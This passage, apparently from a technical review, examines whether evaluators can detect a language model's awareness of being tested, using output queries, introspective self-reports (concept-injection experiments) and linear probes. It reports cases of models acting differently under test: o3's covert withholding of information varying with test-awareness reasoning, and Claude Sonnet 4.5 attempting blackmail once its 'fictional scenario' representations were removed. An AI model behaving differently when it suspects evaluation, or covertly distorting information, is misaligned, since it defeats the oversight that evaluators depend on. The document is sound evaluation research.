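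Attention is harder to recover. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can recover a single attention head exactly. An input of one token shows what the head does with that token's content, because the head has nothing else to attend to. Inputs of two tokens then show how it divides its attention. Most language models use several heads side by side, and the weights of each head cannot be recovered in general. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) explains that heads which attend in the same way affect the output only through their total contribution, so if two such heads cancel each other out, the output is the same as if neither existed.

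Kim and Kim's algorithm recovers the merged heads with $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, where $H$ is the number of heads and $d$ is the length of each vector. For 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 2.1 billion queries for one layer. The learner must also be able to submit arbitrary vectors instead of words and receive exact numbers.

In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* listed deep nonlinear attention as an open problem. In October, Konda proved that for a stack of single-head attention layers without feed-forward steps, the function the stack computes almost always determines how each layer scores tokens. Konda also describes an exception with three layers and two tokens. The middle layer makes both tokens identical, so the last layer's scores don't affect the output, and querying the model can't even reveal whether they are all zero.

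Even when a model's input-output function determines a layer in principle, the layer's effect on the output may be too small to measure. In Konda's proof, the learner uses tokens that differ from one another by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and layer $i$ first affects the average output at order $\varepsilon^{2 \cdot 3^{i-1}}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first layer's effect is on the order of 0.01 and the fourth layer's on the order of $10^{-54}$.

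An evaluator can also make only finitely many queries. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov et al., 2026) proves that for a smooth network with $q$ parameters, the outputs on almost any $2q + 1$ inputs determine the outputs on all others. But no finite set of inputs is enough for every network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, because the network's output can spike between the tested points. The paper also finds that far fewer inputs are needed when the hidden layers are visible.

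An evaluator who sees a language model's score for every token can usually, in effect, read the model's last hidden vector, though in unknown coordinates. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give identical scores on every input, an invertible linear map plus a constant shift converts one model's final hidden vectors into the other's. This requires that the hidden vectors span their whole space and that the output weights ignore no direction in it. The sum-and-difference network violates the second condition, but language models usually satisfy it because their vocabularies have many more tokens than their hidden vectors have numbers.

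The result does not extend to earlier layers, where a suspicion might influence later computation without appearing recognizably in the final vector. It also requires the output probabilities to match exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, constructed models with almost identical output probabilities, but no linear map relates their final vectors. The usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives little weight to improbable outputs, and the models differ mainly in how they score those. The researchers saw something similar in practice among image classifiers that performed about equally well. An evaluator who sees only a model's text, and not its scores, has very little information about the improbable tokens.

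### How well outputs predict in practice

An evaluator may need only a good estimate rather than a proof. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers were correct. After each answer, they asked the model roughly 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recorded the probability of "yes" each time. They trained a linear classifier on these probabilities and compared it with one trained on the model's hidden vector at the last token. The table shows each classifier's AUROC for LLaMA3-70B, an openly available model. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and guessing scores 0.5.

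| Task | Follow-up questions | Hidden vector |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 0.953 | 0.712 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.901 | 0.865 |
| WinoGrande (commonsense reasoning) | 0.545 | 0.551 |
| DHate (hate speech detection) | 0.790 | 1.000 |

The model computes every output from its activations, so these results do not mean that outputs contain more information than activations. The follow-up method runs the model dozens more times, while the hidden-vector classifier uses one vector from one run. The classifier also learned patterns that did not carry over to other data. Trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions, it had an AUROC of 0.490, no better than guessing, compared with 0.896 for follow-up questions.

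The method did less well on closed models, whose internals evaluators can't access. On Natural Questions, it scored 0.676 for GPT-3.5, while a simpler method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary scored 0.706.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. Sam and colleagues found that unrelated sentences also worked as prompts, though generally less well than questions. The classifier can therefore use patterns in the probabilities even if "yes" is not a true report, so its success does not settle whether a model's statements about itself are trustworthy. The researchers also used the same features to identify which model was answering and to detect, with 99% to 100% accuracy, whether a hidden instruction had told a GPT model to put bugs in its code. They had labeled examples to train on in each case, and an evaluator who wanted to detect test awareness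 this way would first need transcripts labeled with the model's actual state.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested how much hidden states improve error detection once an evaluator has made full use of the outputs (*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*). They combined five sources of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and a set of signals that included token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They then added a hidden vector from about 70% of the way through the model. The vector raised AUROC by about 0.004 on a task where models recalled, and sometimes invented, identifiers for cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques. On multiple-choice questions, it raised AUROC by 0.039 for one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

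The gain of 0.004 looks negligible partly because there was little room for improvement. For Llama, outputs alone scored 0.971 on the recall task, and adding the hidden vector closed about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. On multiple choice, outputs alone scored 0.769 and adding the vector closed about 17% of the gap, so hidden states helped about equally on both tasks relative to the room for improvement. Li and colleagues also found that hidden states looked more valuable when token probabilities and repeated samples were left out, because this weakened the outputs-only baseline. A study that reports only how well hidden states perform by themselves can therefore exaggerate what an evaluator loses without them.

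Whether an answer is wrong is a fact about the model's output, and wrong answers often look different from right ones. A suspicion the model doesn't state may leave much less trace in the text, so hidden states could add more to the detection of unstated suspicions than to the detection of wrong answers.

Only one of these experiments tried to predict activations themselves. *How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?* is a post on the forum LessWrong, whose automated filter rejected it. The experiment ran 100 short texts through GPT-2, a small, old model, and summarized the output scores at each token with three numbers: their entropy (a measure of uncertainty), skewness and variance. It used these to predict the first principal component of the hidden vector, which is its position along the direction in which the vectors vary most. The rank correlation between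 predicted and actual values, which would be 1 if their order matched perfectly, was 0.65 at layer 11 and about 0.36 in the earliest layers.

The author concludes that about 40% of the variance in the model's internal structure is recoverable from its outputs, but that figure, the square of 0.65, applies to one component, not the whole vector of 768 numbers. In the sum-and-difference network, the output matches one hidden unit perfectly but contains no information about the other. The author also used GPT-2's activations to find the component and fit the prediction, so an evaluator with access only to outputs could not have done either. Even a perfect prediction would not establish what the component represents.

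### When the hidden state changes behavior under test

Outputs are least informative when the hidden state an evaluator is looking for also changes how the model behaves in tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an example from a joint project with OpenAI. The researchers measured how often the model o3 took covert actions, meaning that it secretly withheld or distorted relevant information. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested from o3's written reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

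Because the researchers edited the reasoning themselves, the experiment shows that written thoughts of being tested influenced what o3 did. Measuring what o3 represented when it wrote nothing about tests takes other methods. An outside evaluator usually could not repeat the experiment, since ordinary query access does not let her edit a model's reasoning partway through.

A made-up case shows how much a model's ability to recognize tests can weaken their results as evidence. Suppose a safe model takes covert actions 1% of the time. An unsafe model takes them 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 25% of the time otherwise. If the unsafe model never recognizes tests, one clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.75 = 1.32 in favor of safety, and 20 independent clean results have a combined ratio of about 258. If it recognizes 95% of tests, the combined ratio is about 1.3.

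Srivastava proved limits of this kind for a model with an internal variable that is rarely active in tests but often active in real use, and whose outputs look safe whenever the variable is inactive. If the variable is active on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test prompts, an evaluator who draws prompts at random needs at least

$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

of them to reduce her chance of missing it to $\eta$. For a variable that is active on one test prompt in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing its effect even once. The model need not be deceptive. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car whose makers hardly ever tested it in snow.

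Srivastava's limit is much weaker for evaluators who choose their prompts instead of drawing them at random. Choosing well could therefore help a great deal, unless the variable responds to something like a secret password, which no feasible search would find. Srivastava also shows that an evaluator who can inspect the model's internals needs a manageable number of samples, but in that result the evaluator also has access to samples from real use. Part of the advantage may come from those samples and not from the inspection.

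Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need access to activations and steering, and should assume that models recognize tests. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from that access, but the o3 figures support its concern. An evaluator without such access can make her tests more like real use, which should increase the share of prompts that the model represents as real. But to tell how well this worked, she would need to know how the model represented those prompts, which is the kind of thing she set out to verify.

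## What a model's reports about itself are worth as evidence

An evaluator can ask a model whether it took a conversation for a test. The answer is evidence of that internal state only if it would probably have been different without it. Many of a model's statements about itself have other causes. Training data contains many descriptions of thoughts and feelings, so a model can give a plausible account of a suspicion it never had. It can also reread the conversation and infer what a system in its position would probably have thought, but the evaluator could make the same inference herself.

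### Conditions for introspection

Researchers disagree about which self-reports count as introspection. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* Under it, a model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the description. One disputed case is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model might infer from its own rambling text that its temperature is high. That would satisfy the lightweight definition, but any other reader could make the same inference from the text.

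Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Song and colleagues' tests found that a model's reports of its temperature followed the style of its text, whatever the actual setting, and that a different model given the same text judged the temperature just as well. The first model lacked privileged access, meaning information about its internal states that nobody could obtain from its inputs and outputs. A report without privileged access may be true, but an evaluator could have worked out the same thing from the transcript.

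Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a self-report to demonstrate introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developer trained it to do so is accurate but not grounded.
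- Internality: the state's influence does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that notices its own strange replies and concludes that someone has tricked it out of its safety training fails this condition.
- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers that it is in the state before or while describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" had become the likeliest next word.

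A model's report can be evidence of an internal state even if the model doesn't represent itself as being in that state (metacognitive representation). For example, if a state makes the model write "love", the word is evidence of that state. The report does need grounding, which means that the state causes it. It also needs internality, which means that the model doesn't just infer the state from its own earlier output, since the evaluator can already read that output.

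### Concept injection

Nobody can check a self-report without knowing the true state. Lindsey got around this by creating the state, using a procedure called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at the last token before the reply.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request with other words. The difference is a vector for the concept of bread.
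3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add the bread vector at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer. In control trials, add nothing.
5. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, names the concept, and claims a detection before mentioning the concept.

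The order matters in the last step because it ensures that the model's report depends on its internal state rather than on reading its own output. Until the model has written something about bread, its text contains no clue that anyone has injected anything.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. The production models that Lindsey tested made no false claims of detection in 100 control trials. If the false-alarm rate were 3%, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one false claim, so a success is probably at least seven times as likely with an injection as without. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments are "kind of on hard mode", because the model had never encountered the task in training and had to do all its introspection in a single pass.

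Lindsey also checked whether the vectors made the model answer yes regardless of the question, and found that they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. But the wording of the question mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, and only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. An outside evaluator is closer to this situation, since she doesn't know which states to warn the model about.

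### Baselines that see only the input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that some apparent successes at introspection need no privileged access. They re-examined an experiment from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, in which researchers picked a direction in a model's activations and gave each sentence one of two labels based on where its activations fell along it. After seeing some labeled sentences, the model predicted the labels of new ones better than chance, which looked like access to its own activations.

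Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' token vectors before any layer had processed them. These input-only classifiers matched or beat the model, so the model could have learned the labels as an ordinary classification task. When the researchers used an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label. These results remove the evidence for privileged access, but they don't show that models lack it, since an arbitrary direction may be too hard to learn from examples.

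A task about conflicting beliefs had the same weakness. Gemma 3-27B had to predict how strongly its own activations favored a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. The model picked the correct level out of three 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did so 57% of the time.

Concept injection rules out this explanation, because the prompt is the same in injected and control trials. Singh and colleagues question what the model detects, because in Lindsey's design "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They separated the two by adding trials that told the model "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt but left its activations unaltered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labeled these trials as injections. When the researchers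 added a third answer option for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and favored "injection", while Qwen favored "no intervention" regardless of the trial type. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models.

Some researchers argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation *about* the model's other representations. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector grew too long might detect injections perfectly without such a representation. An evaluator could still use that program. It matters more to her if the model confuses unusual prompts with injections, because a contrived test is itself unusual text. If the model reports that something is odd, she may be learning only about the prompt, which she can already see.

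### Detection without identification

A model that correctly reports a change may still be wrong about what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model named the injected concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. The most common wrong guess for both models was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

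The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, these guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the concept correctly mostly because the injected vector pushes them toward related words. In another experiment, the researchers made the model say the concept word before the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detection by up to 11.4, with no false alarms in the control trials.

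The controls also show that an injection can easily produce false reports. At one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injections more often than that, so a general bias toward answering yes does not explain all its detections there. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to report that researchers had injected a thought into another model as into itself.

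A model's report that something is unusual may be well grounded even when the explanation that follows is invented, so an evaluator should treat the two parts differently. A specific and unlikely word is better evidence of content than a common one. "Amphitheaters", which Lindsey once injected, would be hard to guess, whereas "apple" from Qwen is almost no evidence.

### Mechanisms that connect a state to a report

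Singh and colleagues ask for evidence from inside the model and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) as a first step. Working mainly with Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues traced the detection of injected thoughts through two groups of features (directions that respond to particular patterns). Gate features promote the default answer that there is no injected thought. Evidence-carrier features, in layers soon after the injection, respond to the added vector and suppress the gate features. The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

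The study also tested whether concept vectors merely contain a "yes" direction. If they did, subtracting one concept vector from another could produce a vector that triggers detection, but its reverse would not. For 23.3% of pairs drawn from easily detected concepts, both directions triggered detection. This is good evidence against a simple yes-bias, but it doesn't show whether the model detects injections in particular or oddities in general.

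Detection also depended on the model's training. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, detection first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favor some responses over others. Models often learn at this stage to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A low rate of self-report may therefore reflect reluctance learned in training.

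In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter task. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model which position had changed, or whether none had. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier text of its own to draw on. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

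The researchers then found the attention heads responsible. When they replaced the outputs of 32 "gate heads" with those from an untouched run, the model answered "none" more often. One or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to another position, it became the most common answer. The experiment therefore establishes grounding directly, at least for this task.

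Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection and introspection are not mutually exclusive. In their view, detecting an internally caused change is introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. They also answer part of the objection by experiment. When they placed the concept words in the text without any injection, the models did not reliably pick those positions. But they kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in calibration, and on untouched text the models wrongly named a position in 11% to 37% of trials on average, far more often than Lindsey's results might lead an evaluator to expect.

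Locating a change may also be an unusually easy kind of self-report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify which one. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Probes could locate changes better than chance even in networks with random weights, so a change can leave a detectable trace because of the network's structure alone. A model that learns to report such a trace may still be unable to report its goals or suspicions.

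### States that models represent but do not report

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no evidence that eight open models from seven families could report changes to their own computation. Ferrara gave each model an ordinary benchmark question, altered part of its computation, and asked whether anything had changed. In sham trials, Ferrara asked the same thing without altering anything. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials, the models' answers distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.5007, essentially no better than guessing.

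The activations still contained the information. In the two models with calibrated injections, a probe detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials correctly, using directions it had not seen in training. An evaluator who recorded only Qwen2.5-7B's yes-or-no answers, which never varied, would have missed that its stated confidence was lower after an alteration. That confidence separated the trials with an AUROC of 0.647.

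Zou and colleagues got much better results from models of similar size, probably in part because they chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best. The choice of layer can matter a lot. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection in their final base model from layer 0 to layer 6, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. Ferrara's result does not show that these models can never report an internal change, but states that arise in ordinary use do not occur at the layer and strength that best suit self-report.

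*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested models' reports of a state that affects their behavior. Earlier researchers had found a direction in several models' activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added this "pain direction" while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. Ferrara also showed each model its own altered answer without adding the direction, to measure how much it could infer from the text alone.

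Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials with the pain direction. Yet when Ferrara had it choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with a sadness direction. Probes distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the report begins. The model's reports therefore omitted something that strongly influenced its choices, whether or not the direction represents pain.

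A better prompt can sometimes get a model to report a state it would otherwise deny. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied injections even though its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting them. Those signs faded in the final layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false-alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An evaluator with only output access could use the same kind of prompt, but would need someone else's injection experiments to know how it affected false alarms.

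All these studies impose a state artificially while the model runs. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) instead studied preferences that a model acquired through training. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden random weights on attributes such as noise and price. The training data contained only choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

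After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated well with the intended weights (0.82), but its stated weights correlated only weakly with the weights its choices revealed (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore act on a preference for some time before it can describe it.

Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their preferences. They estimated how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, which suggests that accurate reports draw on the same components as the choices. This test can identify grounded reports without anyone reading them, but it requires access to the model's internals. An evaluator who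 sees only the model's outputs can compare stated preferences with choices, but cannot check reports this way when they concern states with no visible effect on behavior.

### The part of a representation that a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for these gaps. They developed the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation vector generally disposes a model to write, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how small changes to the vector $h_\ell$ alter the final-layer vectors at the same and later positions. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix $J_\ell$, which stands in for all the remaining layers:

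$$p_\ell(\text{word}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The lens calculates next-token probabilities in the usual way, but with $J_\ell h_\ell$ in place of the final vector. The highest-scoring words don't have to appear in the output. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" scores highly in the middle layers, although the model only writes "8".

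The researchers used the lens to split each concept's vector into two parts: a combination of a few of the lens's word directions, and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped in a different one before it answered. Swapping the word-direction part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in no trials when the researchers stopped it from affecting the word directions.

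The lens is bound to have some link to the model's reports, because the method selects directions by their effect on output. The finding that other uses of the same information bypass those directions is more informative. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the word directions as Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It evidently still used the information that the text was Spanish, in a form that its report did not reflect.

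A state like Ferrara's pain direction might likewise influence a model's choices through a route that cannot feed into its reports. Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude models, and nobody has tested this explanation on Ferrara's models.

A model can sometimes report its awareness of being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the lens detected "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5 before the model had written anything. After the researchers removed the directions for these and related concepts, the model's reasoning called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The directions therefore influenced both what the model wrote about tests and how it behaved. However, the researchers warn that sufficiently automatic misbehavior might bypass these directions, and that the lens can miss concepts with no single-word name.

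In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare a model's reports about itself with human introspection. People can largely introspect only on their slow, step-by-step thinking, and they often invent explanations for the rest. Dehaene and Naccache also cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with its actual method. It is therefore riskier to rely on a model's account of how it reached a decision than on its account of what it currently represents.

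### Claims that self-report can support

An evaluator checking a model's reports of test awareness needs a baseline that uses only the transcript. She can get one by showing the same transcript to a different model and asking whether the conversation looks like a test. If both models say yes about equally often, she has no reason to think that the tested model's answers drew on its earlier internal state. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 often identified evaluations when asked afterward. Without such a comparison, this finding shows that the model can recognize evaluations on request, but not what it represented during them.

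Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines correctly, but the character count appeared in the lens only when they asked for it. In the same way, asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested might put an existing suspicion into a form it can report, or prompt it to form a new one. Its answer is therefore evidence mainly about its state when it answers.

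A model's report about itself can support a modest claim, such as that something unusual is affecting its processing, if someone has measured hit and false-alarm rates for the same model and question. It supports a claim about content only when the content is specific and neither the text nor the model's habits would have suggested it. A model's reports of its reasons and methods need independent support, for instance from its choices or from tools that read its activations.

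A model's failure to report a state is weak evidence that the state is absent. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that an injection occurred, and the model then fails to report one. The table shows how far the measured rates should lower that probability. For Opus 4.1, the table counts only reports that also name the right concept.

| Model and study | Reports when injected | Reports when not injected | Probability of injection after no report |
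|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | about 20% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemma3-27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 0% | 47% |
| Gemma3-27B with the refusal direction removed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 7.3% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pain study (Ferrara) | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Silence is moderately informative only from the modified Gemma, and modifying it required intervention access. These rates also come from models with no evident reason to hide an injection. Silence would be even less informative from a model whose training had discouraged it from reporting that it recognizes tests.

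## What a probe reading shows about what a model represents

Ferrara's probes detected alterations that the models did not report, so an evaluator who can read a model's activations might prefer using a probe to asking the model. But a probe returns a number for any activation vector, whether or not the model represents the state the probe is meant to detect.

### Training and reading a linear probe

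To train a probe for test awareness, a researcher collects prompts, labels each one as a test or an ordinary conversation, runs the model on them, and records an activation vector $a$ at a chosen layer and token. The probe has one weight for each entry of the vector, written together as $w$, and a constant $b$. It computes

$$p(\text{test} \mid a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

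where $w \cdot a$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\sigma$ turns the resulting score into a number between 0 and 1. With more than two labels, a matrix replaces $w$ and softmax replaces $\sigma$, as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) sets out. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the average loss, which for each example is $-\ln$ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.

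Suppose activation vectors had only two entries and training produced $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -2$. The table shows the probe's readings for three new conversations.

| Activation | Score | Probability of "test" | Correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | test | 0.05 |
| (1, 2) | −2 | 0.12 | ordinary | 0.13 |
| (2.5, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | ordinary | 2.13 |

To get a yes-or-no answer, the researcher also has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, the probe wrongly flags the third conversation as a test. At 0.9, it classifies all three correctly, but it would miss any test with a score below about 2.2.

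Researchers have to measure a probe's accuracy on examples left out of training, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit many labels by chance. Leaving out individual tokens may not be enough, since tokens from the same conversation share a topic and wording. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models' written reasoning and kept each chain of reasoning entirely in either the training data or the evaluation data.

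Now suppose that a student pastes in some homework, the activation is (3, 1), and the probe reads 0.95. Someone might take this reading to support any of three claims:

- The activations carry information that separates tests from ordinary conversations, so a probe can decode it.
- The model uses this information in its later computation.
- The state is about being tested, so it can also be wrong, as it would be here.

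Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes a criterion for each claim: information, use and misrepresentation. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only about the information criterion.

### Information that a probe can decode

Harding counts activations as carrying information about a property if someone can find a successful probe for it, meaning one whose average loss on unseen examples is below some threshold. The loss also gives a minimum for the amount of information:

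$$I(\text{label}; a) \ge H(\text{label}) - \text{average loss}$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation, and $I$ is how much the activation reduces it. If half the prompts are tests, $H$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 shows that the activations reduce the uncertainty by at least 0.493, or 71%. A probe with a high loss establishes very little, because a better probe might extract more information.

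This criterion is easy to meet. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A test prompt usually contains clues that it is a test. A probe could learn to detect tests from those clues even if the model never does.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that label words by part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might memorize that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang therefore assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the random labels are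 unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

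The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any assignment of labels to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

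A similar control for test awareness would give each benchmark a random label. If the probe learned these labels almost as well as the real ones, it might be recognizing individual benchmarks and memorizing which are tests.

Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but the method has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights instead of a trained one. That accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, and subtracting it does not isolate the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the preference for simple probes, because the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. By this measure,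 the language model BERT contained at most 12% more information about the grammatical relations between words than a control that gave each word the same vector in every context.

The critics are right that activations contain no more information about a prompt's origin than the prompt itself, because computation can't add information that the prompt lacks. But evaluators rarely want to know the total amount of information, and a model can make the information easier to read. Li and colleagues, in their paper on world models, say that a network has *learned* a representation only if no equally simple function could read the same thing from its input. They warn that this condition often fails. A linear probe can read facts about gender, or about countries and their capitals, from simple counts of which words occur together, so finding such facts in a network's middle layers may show nothing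 about what the network computed. A probe for test awareness needs the same comparison with an input-only baseline, such as a linear classifier trained on the words of the prompt.

#### Where the information is readable

A probe can also miss information because it reads the wrong token. In November 2026, Dimofte and colleagues proposed a way to choose the place before training any probe. They had two openly available models steer an agent through small mazes. At points in each model's reasoning, a probe predicted which of four moves the model would make if it had to answer immediately, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers listed several hundred vocabulary items related to direction, $V$, and used the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues to compute

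$$\text{loudness} = \log \sum_{v \in V} p_\ell(v)$$

where $p_\ell(v)$ is the probability that the lens gives to item $v$ at layer $\ell$. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on the 20 loudest positions in each chain was right 80.0% of the time at such positions and 60.9% of the time at random ones. A probe trained on random positions also did better at the loud ones, 75.1% against 65.5%, so the advantage doesn't come only from the choice of training data. The exact layer mattered less. The loudest layer scored 80.0% and the best layer 81.8%.

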